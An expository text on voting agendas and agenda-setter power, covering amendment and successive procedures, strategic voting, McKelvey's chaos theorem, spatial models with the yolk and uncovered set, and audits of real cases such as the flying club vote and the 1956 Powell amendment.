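Strategic voting reverses this. Under an amendment agenda, an early alternative benefits because voters compare what would follow if it survived with what would follow if it didn't. Under a successive agenda, the first alternative only has to beat whatever the group would choose after rejecting it. Barberà and Gerber prove that, under both procedures and when there are no ties, an alternative that can win in some order can also win in an order that puts it first. Going first doesn't guarantee a win, though. With strategic voters, A still loses in the amendment order A, B, C.

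The last place on the agenda is particularly bad when voters are strategic. Horan shows that under an amendment agenda, the last alternative wins only if it is the Condorcet winner. This follows from the shortcut, in which the chair starts the list with the last alternative and works backwards. The first alternative the chair reaches that beats it joins the list and replaces it as the likely winner. Under a successive agenda, each of the last two alternatives wins only if it is the Condorcet winner, because it has to beat the other one and then every earlier alternative.

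A legislature that puts the status quo last in an amendment agenda therefore gives it the best position if members vote sincerely and the worst if they vote strategically.

Barberà and Gerber find that fully informed strategic voters elect a Condorcet winner, if there is one, under either procedure and in any voting order. If there isn't one, the agenda setter can reach at least as many outcomes with successive agendas as with amendment agendas, and sometimes more. Under an amendment agenda, a winner placed first must survive a series of comparisons, whereas a winner under a successive agenda needs to beat only one alternative.

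If this board's members vote strategically, D can't win under any amendment agenda, but it wins under the successive order D, C, A, B. A would beat B at the last vote, so the vote on C is a choice between C and A, which C wins. The vote on D is therefore a choice between D and C. Voters 1 and 2 prefer D, so the board accepts it at the first vote. D wins even though everyone prefers B to D and votes strategically with full information. Rejecting D would have led to C, because B was too far down the order to win.

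The setter can find such an order by listing the options so that each beats the next. Here D beats C, C beats A, and A beats B, so the order D, C, A, B makes D win. Nicholas Miller showed in 1977 that with strategic voters, every member of the top cycle can win under some successive agenda.

### Agendas of other forms

Much of the argument that strategic voting limits a setter's power is based on amendment agendas. In *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987) describe the usual claim that a setter has almost dictatorial influence over sincere voters but considerably less over strategic ones. They object that real committees and legislatures, notably the US Congress, often use other kinds of agendas. When they include every kind that common parliamentary practice allows, the setter's influence grows, even if everyone votes strategically.

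In any tree of majority votes between two branches, strategic voters still choose something from the top cycle. At least one end of the tree holds a member of the top cycle. At each vote on the path from there back to the first vote, one branch leads to a member of the top cycle, and only another member can beat it. Therefore, although other forms of agenda can lack the extra protection of an amendment agenda, they can't defeat a Condorcet winner if voters are strategic and fully informed.

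Horan examines what a broad range of legislative agendas can do. When two amendments to a bill are incompatible, for example, the US Congress votes on the first and moves to the second only if the first fails. It then votes between the resulting version of the bill and the status quo. This is partly a successive agenda and partly an amendment agenda. A chair can solve it backwards by first checking which versions of the bill would survive the final vote, then treating a vote for any other version as a vote for the status quo.

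Horan calls an agenda *simple* if it meets two conditions. First, the next question depends only on which alternatives remain. Second, when a vote puts some alternatives at risk and leaves others safe, the group must settle the contest among those at risk before it votes on the safe ones. Amendment and successive agendas are both simple, and so is voting on a set of new bylaws one at a time.

A decision rule here states which alternative wins for each profile and each set of available alternatives. When voters are strategic, simple agendas can produce exactly those decision rules that meet two conditions.

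The first condition is that any set of two or more alternatives can be split into two parts so that the overall winner is the majority choice between the winners of the parts. The parts may overlap, but neither may contain the other. The amendment order A, B, C, D splits the alternatives into {A, C, D} and {B, C, D}, while the successive order splits them into {A} and {B, C, D}. The second condition is that removing an alternative that loses to all the others never changes the outcome.

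The first condition requires only one suitable split. If it required every split to lead to the same winner, the majority relation would have to be a clear ranking for every profile, which majority cycles make impossible.

Horan also proves that each rule of this kind comes from only one simple agenda, and that the rule's outcomes on three-way cycles are enough to identify that agenda. Two such rules that give the same outcome on every three-way cycle therefore give the same outcome in all other cases too.

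Simple agendas also ensure that a winning alternative still wins if one voter moves it up in their ranking. Some other agendas lack this property. Horan constructs one with five alternatives in which the winner loses after gaining enough support to beat a rival that used to beat it. Congress sometimes uses agendas that aren't simple. In one of them, members vote on amendments to a bill and to a substitute bill before choosing between the two, but Horan finds that this agenda still has the property.

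### When voters are unsure of one another

The calculations for strategic voting all assume that people can predict the later votes. When Lehtinen drops that assumption, the usual claim that strategic voting reduces the effect of order looks much weaker.

His example has three voters and three alternatives, X, Y and Z. Two voters give X a value of 1, Y a value of 0.9 and Z a value of 0. The third gives Y 1, Z 0.9 and X 0. X is the Condorcet winner. The first vote is between X and Y, and the winner meets Z. Everyone thinks X has a 70 per cent chance of beating Z, and Y a 90 per cent chance. For the first two voters, supporting X has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and supporting Y has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. They vote for Y even though they prefer X, because Y seems more likely to keep out Z. Y wins both votes. If X enters last instead, it beats the alternative it meets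 and wins. The outcome therefore depends on the order of votes even though there is a Condorcet winner and no cycle.

Lehtinen admits that he made up those probabilities, but in his simulations voters form their own estimates from imperfect information. Each setup has 1,000 elections with 201 voters, amendment agendas, and randomly drawn preferences. For the last vote, each voter gets a noisy signal of how many people prefer one alternative to the other. For earlier votes, the signals may also include a noisy measure of the difference in the total value the group places on each alternative. Across setups, the noise ranges from about 0.1 to 1.3 times the typical variation in what voters are trying to estimate. Voters know how reliable their signals are, but they don't revise their estimates as the votes proceed. At each vote they choose the branch with the higher expected value.

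He measures path dependence as the probability that two orders picked at random (possibly the same one twice) lead to different outcomes. To calculate it, he squares the share of orders in which each alternative wins, adds up the squares, and subtracts the total from 1. For the board with four proposals, this probability is 0.69 under sincere amendment voting and 0.625 under fully informed strategic voting.

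In the simulations with four and six alternatives, strategic voting raised this measure of path dependence on average, mainly because Condorcet winners were common. With six alternatives, 69.9 per cent of the elections had one. Sincere voters elect a Condorcet winner in every order, but strategic voters with imperfect information often don't. In the elections without a Condorcet winner, strategic voting lowered path dependence, because strategic votes tended to go to the alternative with the highest total value. This reduction was too small to offset the increase in the other elections. With ten alternatives, strategic voting lowered the average in a few setups where voters had nearly complete information, but Lehtinen ran only 50 elections for each and calls the results highly tentative.

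The size of the effect in a real assembly is uncertain. Random preferences produce many close contests, where later votes are hard to predict, but members of a parliament with disciplined parties can often predict them well. However, real electorates seem to have Condorcet winners more often than random ones, and in those cases strategic voting can only add to path dependence. For a small board whose members know one another's rankings, working backwards gives a reasonable forecast. In a large assembly with uncertain votes, the order may matter even if the chair has found a Condorcet winner.

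## How far control of the agenda reaches

So far, the agenda setter has only arranged a fixed list of alternatives. Committee chairs and people who draft bills can often also write new proposals, sometimes between one vote and the next. This can give them much more control, because a small change to a proposal may win over just enough members to pass it.

Theorists study this by treating each policy as a point in a space, with one dimension for each thing the group has to decide. If a council is changing its spending on schools and roads, (1, −2) could mean one million more for schools and two million less for roads. Each voter has an *ideal point*, the policy they like best. In the simplest models, voters have *Euclidean* preferences, which means they always prefer whichever of two policies is nearer to their ideal point.

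### When a policy can survive every challenge

On a single line, Euclidean preferences are single-peaked, so the median voter's ideal point beats every other policy. With two or more dimensions, usually no policy does. In 1967, the American economist Charles Plott showed how symmetric the voters' ideal points must be for an unbeaten policy to exist. Suppose the number of voters is odd, their preferences are Euclidean, and no two share an ideal point. A policy is then unbeaten if and only if it is one voter's ideal point and the other voters can be paired so that the ideal points in each pair lie in exactly opposite directions from it.

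Five voters with ideal points at (2, 2), (0, 0), (4, 4), (0, 4) and (4, 0) meet this condition. Any move away from (2, 2) takes the policy further from the voter in the middle and from at least one voter in each opposite pair, so at least three of the five oppose it. If the ideal point at (4, 4) moves to (4, 5), it is no longer directly opposite the one at (0, 0), and every policy loses to some other policy.

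*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) uses an equivalent test based on *median lines*. A line is a median line if no more than half of the ideal points lie on either side of it. A policy is unbeaten if every median line passes through it. If a median line misses the policy, a majority prefers a point just short of the policy's mirror image across that line. This majority consists of everyone whose ideal point is on the line or on the far side of it.

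When there is an unbeaten policy, majorities rank all other policies by how close they are to it, so no sequence of sincere votes can move the outcome further from it.

### Three votes that leave everyone worse off

Three voters have ideal points at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the current policy is (1, 1). These ideal points don't lie on one line, so Plott's condition fails. A setter makes three proposals in turn, and everyone votes sincerely. The table shows how far each policy is from each voter's ideal point.

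| Policy | Voter 1, at (0, 0) | Voter 2, at (4, 0) | Voter 3, at (0, 4) | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 3.16 | 3.16 | Current policy |
| (1, −0.9) | 1.35 | 3.13 | 5.00 | 1 and 2 |
| (4.8, 2.9) | 5.61 | 3.01 | 4.92 | 2 and 3 |
| (−4.7, 2.9) | 5.52 | 9.17 | 4.83 | 1 and 3 |

The setter finds each proposal by choosing two voters and reflecting the current policy across the line through their ideal points.

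1. The line through the ideal points of voters 1 and 2 is the horizontal axis. The mirror image of (1, 1) is (1, −1). Both voters would be indifferent between these two policies, so the setter stops slightly short, at (1, −0.9).
2. The line through the ideal points of voters 2 and 3 contains all points whose coordinates add up to 4. The mirror image of (1, −0.9) across it is (4.9, 3), and the setter proposes (4.8, 2.9).
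3. The line through the ideal points of voters 1 and 3 is the vertical axis. The mirror image of (4.8, 2.9) is (−4.8, 2.9), and the setter proposes (−4.7, 2.9).

Each proposal moves the policy slightly closer to what two voters want and much further from what the third wants. After three majority decisions, all three voters like the resulting policy less than the one they started with.

Few setters would want (−4.7, 2.9) as the final policy, but passing through a point like this can be useful. Suppose voter 2 sets the agenda and wants (4, 0). Voters 1 and 3 would reject it in favour of (1, 1). But once the group has accepted (4.8, 2.9), voter 1 prefers (4, 0), which is 4 units away instead of 5.61. Voter 2 can therefore get their ideal policy with three votes.

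### What the chaos theorem establishes

In 1976, the American political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that if every policy can be beaten by another, a finite sequence of proposals can lead from any policy to any other, with each proposal beating the one before it. His theorem covers voters with Euclidean preferences over two or more dimensions, and he extended it to much more general preferences in 1979. Norman Schofield proved a related theorem in 1978 for voters with smooth utility functions, and found conditions under which the policy can move along a continuous path instead of jumping. Jeffrey Banks later corrected some of Schofield's proofs.

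*Equilibrium Agenda Formation* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, 2001) states McKelvey's result in terms of the top cycle. In these spaces, the top cycle contains either a single policy or every possible policy. It nearly always contains every policy, because Plott's condition almost never holds.

The mirror step helps explain why. Feld and colleagues locate the centre of the electorate with the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. If every policy can be beaten, the yolk has a positive radius, and in two dimensions at least three median lines just touch its edge. Wherever the current policy is, it lies on the same side of one of these lines as the yolk's centre. Its mirror image across that line is further from the centre, so the setter can find a winning proposal further out. By repeating this with suitable lines, the setter can move the policy as far out as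 they like. From far enough away, the target will win, because a policy always beats another that is further from the centre by more than the yolk's diameter.

This gives the setter complete control only under several further assumptions.

- The setter knows every voter's preferences.
- Everyone votes sincerely and accepts even a tiny improvement. In the first vote of the example, voter 2 gets only 0.03 units closer to their ideal point.
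- The setter can make as many proposals as they like, however much these differ from the current policy.
- The voting starts from the status quo, and the group never has to compare the final proposal with it.

McKelvey's result, often called the "chaos theorem", establishes that certain paths exist. It doesn't predict that policies will follow them, because someone still has to find a path and make the proposals. If nobody makes a proposal in the example, the policy stays at (1, 1). Dutta and colleagues note that researchers have debated whether "chaos" is a suitable name, and that models of how agendas form often give specific predictions. In 1987, for instance, Banks and Gasmi obtained sharp predictions for three-member committees in which each member could make one proposal.

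The theorem undermines a chair's common defence that a policy is reasonable just because a majority approved every step towards it, because in most policy spaces some sequence of majority votes leads to any given policy.

### Why it is easier to move towards the centre

Feld and colleagues argue that the setter's power depends on the size of the yolk. Each vote can move the policy away from the centre by at most the yolk's diameter, because a proposal further out can't win.

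In the example, the yolk is the circle that just fits inside the triangle of ideal points. Its centre is at about (1.17, 1.17), and its diameter is about 2.34. The starting policy is 0.24 units from the centre, and (−4.7, 2.9) is 6.1 units from the centre. Only one of the procedures below has a limit high enough to allow an outcome that far away.

| Procedure | Limit on outward movement | Furthest possible distance from the centre in the example |
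|---|---|---|
| One vote | 1 diameter | 2.6 |
| Three votes on proposals made one at a time, with sincere voters | 3 diameters | 7.3 |
| Amendment agenda announced in advance, with strategic voters | 2 diameters | 4.9 |
| Amendment agenda with the status quo last | 1 diameter | 2.6 |

The last limit applies however people vote, because the winner has to beat the status quo in the final vote. If that vote were between (−4.7, 2.9) and (1, 1), all three voters would choose (1, 1).

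The limit for strategic voters comes from the *uncovered set*, which Nicholas Miller introduced in 1980. One policy *covers* another if it beats that policy, beats everything that policy beats, and beats or ties everything that policy ties with. The uncovered set contains every policy that no other policy covers. When there are no ties, this is equivalent to the previous section's definition, in which an uncovered policy can beat any rival directly or through one intermediate policy. Shepsle and Weingast showed in 1984 that if the setter must announce an amendment agenda in advance and voters are strategic, the outcome can't be a policy that the status quo covers. A policy covers any policy more than two diameters further from the centre than it is, which gives the limit in the table.

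Moving policy inward is much easier. Feld and colleagues prove that a setter can reach any policy closer to the centre in at most two votes, whether people vote sincerely or strategically. A policy can cover only policies further from the centre than itself. The status quo therefore can't cover a more central target, so the setter can reach it directly or through one intermediate proposal.

To move the policy outward quickly, the setter has to make it jump back and forth across the space, as in the example. A rule or custom that limits the size of each change makes this much harder. Feld and colleagues work out a case in which the yolk has a radius of 1 and no proposal can be more than 6 units from the current policy. If the policy is 2 units from the centre, the setter can still move it out to 4 units in one vote, as without the rule. From 10 units the setter can only reach about 10.6, and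 from 30 units about 30.2.

Feld and colleagues conclude that plausible agendas will usually lead to outcomes near the centre. McKelvey showed in 1986 that several kinds of political competition also lead to outcomes in the uncovered set. This is less reassuring when the yolk is large compared with the spread of voters' ideal points. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small in most cases and probably to shrink as more voters join, but it can be large with only three voters. In the example, the area within two diameters of the centre includes the whole triangle and a good deal beyond it. Feld and colleagues' calculations also assume Euclidean preferences, although they think the general pattern would hold for others.

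### A setter who can respond to each vote

The limit for strategic voters assumes that the setter announces the whole agenda in advance. In practice, a chair can often wait for the result of one vote before deciding what to propose next. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when the setter can wait like this but can't make binding promises about later proposals.

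Their model has a known number of rounds. In each round, the setter proposes a policy, and the group votes between it and the current default. The winner becomes the default for the next round, and the default after the last round takes effect. The setter doesn't vote, and everyone else votes strategically and correctly predicts what she will do later.

A group's decision is *manipulable* if, for every policy other than the setter's favourite, there is another policy that both she and a majority of voters strictly prefer. If the decision is manipulable and there are enough rounds, the setter gets her favourite policy in every equilibrium, whatever the initial default.

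In an example with four policies, Z is the initial default, and the setter prefers W to X, X to Y, and Y to Z. The three voters' rankings, from best to worst, are ZWXY, XYZW and YZWX. In majority votes, Y beats Z, X beats Y, and W beats X. The decision is therefore manipulable, since from any policy except W the setter can find another that both she and a majority prefer. Yet all three voters prefer Z to W.

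- **One round:** The setter proposes Y, the only policy that can beat Z. It passes.
- **Two rounds:** The setter proposes Y first. If the group rejects it, Z is still the default and she will get Y in the last round. If the group accepts it, she will propose X in the last round and win. The first vote is really a choice between Y and X. A majority prefers X, so Y passes and X is the final result.
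- **Three rounds:** The setter again starts with Y. If the group rejects it, two rounds remain with Z as the default, which leads to X. If the group accepts it, she can propose X and then W. The first vote is now a choice between X and W. A majority prefers W, so the setter gets her favourite.

The voters know they will end up with W, and they all prefer Z. They still can't keep Z, because a majority would accept Y if Z were the default in the last round, and the setter can't promise not to propose Y. If she announced an amendment agenda in advance, she could get these strategic voters to choose X, but not W.

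The general proof repeats this reasoning. With one round left, the setter gets her favourite among the policies that a majority prefers to the default. Each extra round lets her improve the result again in the same way, and a majority always prefers the improved result to what it would get by refusing. With a finite number of policies and no indifference, she needs at most one round fewer than the number of policies. If the decision isn't manipulable, there is some policy other than her favourite that she can't improve on, and it stays in place if it is the initial default.

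### When a decision is manipulable

A decision over a short list of policies may or may not be manipulable, but Ali and colleagues prove that a decision is almost always manipulable when preferences are Euclidean in three or more dimensions. This holds whenever no four ideal points, including the setter's, lie in the same plane (with more than three dimensions, this must be true for every choice of three dimensions).

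For three dimensions, the proof starts with a plane through the current policy, perpendicular to the line from that policy to the setter's ideal point. A small move within this plane leaves the setter almost no worse off. Because the ideal points lack the symmetry that Plott's condition requires, some such move wins a majority. The setter then tilts the move slightly towards her ideal point. She now prefers the new policy to the old one, and if the tilt is small enough, the majority still does too.

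The setter can't always manipulate a two-dimensional decision, because the plane becomes a line, and the median voter on that line may oppose any move along it. If the setter's ideal point lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' ideal points, she can never manipulate a two-dimensional decision. She can therefore gain by adding a third issue to the same vote, even one that is already settled in her favour.

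The result also holds when voters nearly agree. Suppose their ideal points are close together and the setter's is far away. If she announces an amendment agenda in advance, she can move the outcome only a short distance from the initial default, and the limit on that distance shrinks towards zero as the voters' ideal points come together. If she can instead respond to each vote, she can bring the group as close as she likes to her own ideal point, given enough rounds.

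The setter can also manipulate decisions about how to divide money, as long as no single voter has a veto. If q of n voters can pass a proposal, she needs at most n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up, to get her favourite policy. For a board of nine, that is at most three rounds under simple majority rule and nine if a proposal needs eight votes. She can manipulate any other decision too if payments or local spending projects are added to it.

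A final vote between a bill and the status quo offers less protection if the agenda setter can introduce another bill afterwards. Ali and colleagues point out that each round in their model can represent a separate bill with its own final vote.

The deadline matters because it lets the setter make a final offer. Diermeier and Fong (2011) and Anesi and Seidmann (2014) studied similar models without a fixed last round. Without a deadline, the setter in the four-policy example gets only Y. Once Y is in place, voters know that accepting X would lead to W, and a majority refuses X because they prefer Y to W. A setter may therefore benefit from creating a deadline, if it leaves time for several proposals.

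Ali and colleagues make the strong assumptions that one person controls all the proposals, knows everyone's preferences, and faces voters who can't agree to act together. They suggest that voting blocs might weaken this person's power, but don't analyse such blocs. They also cite Berry and Fowler, who found that the chairs of US congressional committees have disproportionate influence over policy. This finding fits the model, although chairs may have influence for other reasons too.

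### What a setter can reach with a fixed agenda

A setter who must fix the agenda in advance may still have a great deal of power. With strategic voters, an amendment agenda can lead only to outcomes in the Banks set, while a successive agenda can lead to anything in the top cycle. In McKelvey's setting, the top cycle is usually the whole space of alternatives, so under a successive agenda, voting strategically may not protect voters from the setter at all.

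In the spatial example, suppose the three voters vote strategically on a successive agenda in the order (−4.7, 2.9), (4.8, 2.9), (1, −0.9), (1, 1). In the last vote, (1, −0.9) would beat (1, 1). In the vote before, (4.8, 2.9) would win because a majority prefers it to (1, −0.9). The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between (−4.7, 2.9) and (4.8, 2.9). Voters 1 and 3 prefer (−4.7, 2.9), so the group accepts it immediately, even though all three voters prefer (1, 1), which was also on the agenda.

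Barberà and Gerber also compare voting thresholds and find that, under both procedures, simple majority rule gives the widest range of profiles in which the order makes no difference to strategic voters. Order stops mattering when one alternative has enough votes to beat every other and no other has enough to beat it. A higher threshold makes it harder for one alternative to beat all the others.

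When voting order matters, a higher threshold can reduce or increase the agenda setter's choices. Suppose two voters rank the alternatives ABC, two rank them BCA, and one ranks them CAB. If neither alternative in a vote reaches the threshold, the one later on the agenda wins.

| Votes needed out of five | Two-way wins that reach the threshold | Alternatives the setter can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A over B, B over C, C over A | A, B, C |
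| 4 | B over C | A, B |
| 5 | None | A, B, C |

When an alternative needs all five votes to beat another, none can, and whichever comes last wins. Barberà and Gerber prove that under an amendment agenda, the setter can reach any outcome under unanimity rule that they could reach under another threshold. This assumes the setter can choose which alternative comes last. If the rules reserve that place for the status quo, unanimity protects the status quo instead.

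### How hard it is to find a winning order

A setter who can choose the voting order still has to find one that produces the outcome they want. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015) show in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* that a computer can find such an order efficiently for both amendment and successive agendas when it has the voters' full rankings.

With sincere voters and an amendment agenda, the setter can work backwards from the alternative they want. They put it last and put the alternatives it beats just before it. Before that group, they put any remaining alternatives that lose to at least one member of the group, and so on. This works for any member of the top cycle when there are no ties.

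Strategic voting makes the search harder. Gerhard Woeginger proved in 2003 that deciding whether an alternative belongs to the Banks set is *NP-complete*, so no known method can solve every large case quickly. Incomplete rankings cause similar difficulties. Bredereck and colleagues find that, under both amendment and successive agendas, telling whether an alternative could win is then NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult in general. Checking whether an alternative is certain to win is also hard in general for amendment agendas, but there is an efficient method for successive agendas.

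Some researchers hope that this kind of computational difficulty will deter manipulation. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025) cites this hope as one reason to study agenda setters who persuade members to attend or abstain, or who decide which proposals are eligible. The difficulty offers little protection to a small committee, because six proposals have only 360 amendment orders and a laptop can check them all almost instantly.

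The voters' preferences are often a more effective obstacle. Bredereck and colleagues also tested real election data and found that a chair typically could not control the result through the agenda, as we would expect if most elections have a Condorcet winner. However, they tested only the ordering of a given list of alternatives, so their results don't show whether a chair who can add new ones would be similarly limited.

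## Finding out whether the order decided a real vote

After a close decision, people on the losing side often say that a different order would have given a different result. Under an amendment agenda, they are right if and only if the winner was not a Condorcet winner, assuming that members voted sincerely, no vote tied, and the rules allowed every order. A Condorcet winner would have won in any order. Any other winner loses to at least one rival, so an order that began with a vote between those two would have eliminated it immediately.

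The minutes show that the winner beat every alternative it met, but not how it would have done against those eliminated before it entered. If a group considered six proposals and the fourth won, it met the survivor of the first three, then the fifth and the sixth, so two comparisons are missing. If the sixth won, it met only one rival, and four comparisons are missing. The minutes of a successive agenda show less, because a vote to reject one alternative doesn't show what members wanted instead.

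### How to audit a vote

Someone who wants to know whether the order decided a particular vote can work through five steps.

1. **Reconstruct the agenda.** List every alternative, including the status quo, and every vote with its count. Note who chose the order and which rules limited that choice.
2. **Find out what members preferred.** Use evidence that doesn't come from the disputed votes.
3. **Build the table of two-way results.** Mark every comparison in which missing answers could change the winner.
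4. **Recompute the outcome.** Do this for each order that the rules allowed, once with sincere voters and once with strategic ones.
5. **Look for other explanations.** The result may have changed for reasons unrelated to the order.

The second step is usually the hardest. A member who voted for A over B may have preferred B but expected B to lose to something worse in a later vote. A researcher who reads that vote as a preference for A may find a cycle that never existed, or miss one that did. Only the last vote can safely be read as a true preference, since even strategic voters choose the option they prefer there.

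The best evidence is a set of rankings that members gave before they knew the agenda. Party officials' counts of how members intended to vote can also help, as can a later vote between two options that were never put against each other. A questionnaire after the meeting is weaker evidence, since people may adjust their answers to fit the decision.

The fourth step can give different answers for sincere and strategic voters. Take the board whose members rank four proposals ABDC, BDCA and CABD, and suppose D is the status quo, which must come last. That leaves three of the twelve amendment orders. If the members vote sincerely, A wins under one of these orders, B under another and D under the third, but if they vote strategically, A wins under all three. So if A won, an auditor would need to know whether the members voted sincerely or strategically before deciding whether the order determined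 the result.

For the fifth step, these are the explanations most worth checking.

| Other explanation | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| Members changed their minds | New information or proposals that arrived between the votes |
| Different people voted | Attendance at each vote, compared with the margins |
| Opponents supported an amendment to wreck a proposal | Members who voted for the amendment and then against the amended proposal |
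| A tie-breaking rule settled the result | Tied votes, and who had the casting vote |
| Members exchanged support | Votes for proposals that clearly hurt the people who voted for them |

An audit may also be inconclusive. If a decisive comparison could go either way depending on the missing answers, we can't tell from the available evidence whether the order mattered.

### The flying club

The most famous case in this field is a large flying club's vote on a new fleet of aircraft. Michael Levine and Charles Plott, who belonged to the club, describe it in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine 1978). Earlier meetings had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred. Members disagreed strongly about those that remained, and the club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Levine and Plott had an opportunity to shape the agenda, so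 they designed one to produce the fleet they wanted.

Levine and Plott (1977), in *Agenda Influence and its Implications*, describe the club's vote for lawyers. Under their agenda, members voted on features of the fleet rather than choosing between complete fleets, so each vote eliminated every fleet with the losing feature. The members voted 14 to 6 for seven planes but split 10 to 10 on the secondary type of aircraft. During the meeting, the chairman tried to change the order of the questions, but the club kept to the agenda and ended up with the fleet that Levine and Plott had aimed for.

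A later questionnaire, a kind of evidence that most audits lack, showed that another fleet was the Condorcet winner. The club had therefore rejected the strongest alternative even though majority preferences had no cycle at the top. Under an amendment agenda that compared whole fleets, sincere voters would have chosen that fleet whatever the order of the votes.

Grouping the alternatives makes this possible. In a smaller example, three members rank four fleets ADBC, BDCA and CDAB. D is the Condorcet winner, as it was in the first section, which used the same rankings. The members first choose between a group containing A and D and a group containing B and C.

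Voter 1 chooses the first group because it contains both their favourites. Voter 2 prefers the second group, which contains their first and third choices, to the first, which contains their second and fourth. The result therefore depends on voter 3. If voter 3 votes for the group containing their favourite, C, the second group wins, and the board then chooses B, voter 3's last choice, over C. If voter 3 instead votes for the first group to avoid B, that group wins, and D beats A.

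Levine and Plott based their theory on this kind of uncertainty. In their model, a member facing two groups of alternatives may vote for the group containing their favourite, avoid the group containing their least favourite, or choose the group with the higher average value. They treated each member's choice of rule as random, so an agenda setter only needs to know roughly how common each rule is.

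The club's decision is a single case, and the people who analysed it had a stake in the outcome. The tie on the secondary type means one changed vote could have settled that question. If members adjusted their later answers to justify the club's decision, the chosen fleet would have looked more popular than it was, but another fleet still came out ahead in the questionnaire. Members who had lost the argument may also have used the questionnaire to complain.

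### Repeating the vote in a laboratory

Levine and Plott couldn't hold the club's meeting again with a different agenda, so they tested the idea in a laboratory. Each group of 21 paid students had to choose one of five alternatives, and a payoff table set how much each student would earn from each alternative. This completed the second step of the audit, because the experimenters had created the students' preferences and knew them all. They used the same payoff table with four different agendas.

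Three of the four groups chose the alternative that the theory predicted, and the exception had held a straw vote first. If each group had picked one of the five alternatives at random, the probability of three or more correct predictions would have been about 2.7 per cent. That is a weak standard, though, since real groups don't choose at random. A more demanding test is whether the agenda could stop a group from choosing the Condorcet winner, which was alternative 1, and it did.

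The experiment shows that an agenda can change the result, but it included too few groups to show how often this happens. The straw vote may help explain the failed prediction, because it tells members how later votes are likely to go, and they need to know this to vote strategically and so protect a Condorcet winner. But one group isn't enough to establish that the straw vote caused the failure.

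Plott and Levine concluded that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental" and that the agenda can influence a committee "within a range of circumstances". They said that their principles for predicting this influence needed improvement. The 1977 and 1978 articles shouldn't count as two independent confirmations, because both came from one working paper, Levine and Plott (1975), *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*.

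The students also had little chance to talk, unlike members of most real committees. Several theories and some related experiments suggested that the agenda would matter less if members could communicate freely. Cohen, Levine and Plott tested this in *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), using their "chocolate pizza" design, which encouraged discussion and interaction. They report that the agenda was still a predominant factor in the group's choice, which makes restricted communication a less convincing explanation for the first results. However, two of the three researchers had also run the earlier experiments, so this was not an independent check.

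In the later *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, Plott and Merlob let an organiser steer a group by choosing its subcommittees, their chairs and their voting rules. The results were close to the *core* of the game, the set of outcomes that no coalition has both the power and the desire to change. The participants thought the procedure was fair, so an auditor shouldn't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that the procedure had no effect.

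### When the table shows no reason for the order to matter

The order can also affect a group's decisions through its members' sense of obligation to one another. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy (2020) studied three-member committees that voted separately on three proposals. Each proposal, if passed, gave a different member six points and took two points from each of the others. The members knew everyone's payoffs.

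Every proposal therefore hurt a majority. If everyone cared only about their own points, every proposal would fail, and the order wouldn't matter. In the last vote, the two members hurt by the proposal would have no reason to support it. Since no one could expect that vote to reward earlier support, no one would have a reason to offer it.

The experiment had 225 participants at the University of Konstanz. In some sessions a chair chose the order, and in others a computer chose it at random. Some committees could see how each member had voted, while others saw only whether a proposal had passed. Participants couldn't communicate and voted in 12 rounds with new partners each time, so they couldn't build a reputation.

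Early proposals did better whether a chair or the computer had chosen the order. Some members supported the first proposal hoping that its beneficiary would return the favour, although the beneficiary didn't have to. Most chairs put their own proposals in advantageous positions, and this worked especially well when votes were public. Members disadvantaged by the order sometimes withheld their votes from the chair's proposal, mainly when votes were secret, but too rarely to deter chairs. Committees with a chair passed more proposals, partly because chairs returned favours more often than other members did.

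An auditor who only worked out the selfish outcome would have found no effect of the order here. The 225 participants formed only 13 separate matching groups, and people in the same group could influence one another over the 12 rounds, so the study may not have 225 independent observations. The random order is still a strength of the design, because no chair could choose it to suit a proposal that was already popular.

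### The Powell amendment

Votes in legislatures have higher stakes, but researchers have less control over the conditions. The American political scientist William Riker collected historical cases in which he thought a politician had changed the result by changing the agenda. *Can Populism Be Defended* traces his view of politics as a state of disequilibrium to results in social choice theory, especially Condorcet's cycle. If he was right about these cases, a legislature's decisions may reflect politicians' tactics more than what most members want.

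Riker's best-known example is a 1956 bill to give American states federal money for building schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democratic congressman from New York, proposed an amendment to deny the money to segregated schools. The House of Representatives adopted the amendment by 225 votes to 192, then rejected the amended bill by 224 to 194. Futility Closet's *Addition and Subtraction* (2013) summarises the preferences that Riker attributed to three blocs.

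| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | No bill | Amended bill | Original bill |
| Northern Democrats | Amended bill | Original bill | No bill |
| Southern Democrats | Original bill | No bill | Amended bill |

If any two blocs form a majority, the result is a cycle. The amended bill beats the original, the original beats no bill, and no bill beats the amended bill. On this reading, a majority wanted to pass the original bill, but the amendment caused it to fail.

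House procedure put the status quo last, so these three alternatives could be voted on in only one order. The result depended on whether the amendment reached the floor. An audit should therefore compare the actual result with the result of a direct vote between the original bill and no bill, as well as with the results under other orders.

*In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress* (Finocchiaro and Jenkins, 2006) sets out three conditions for a "killer amendment": the original bill would beat the status quo, the amended bill would beat the original, and the status quo would beat the amended bill. In the Powell case, the House's final vote is good evidence for the third condition, but the first two are much less certain.

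The House never voted on the original bill against the status quo. Riker assumed that most southern Democrats would have supported the bill, but several later researchers have disputed this assumption, including Krehbiel and Rivers in 1990. Evidence from outside the disputed votes now favours Riker on this point. Finocchiaro and Jenkins report that Evans and colleagues found counts by party whips, the officials who track how members plan to vote. The whips had listed enough southern Democrats as "yes" or "leaning yes" for the original bill to pass easily. Members may have told the whips what they wanted to hear, but the counts do at least concern the choice between the original bill and the status quo.

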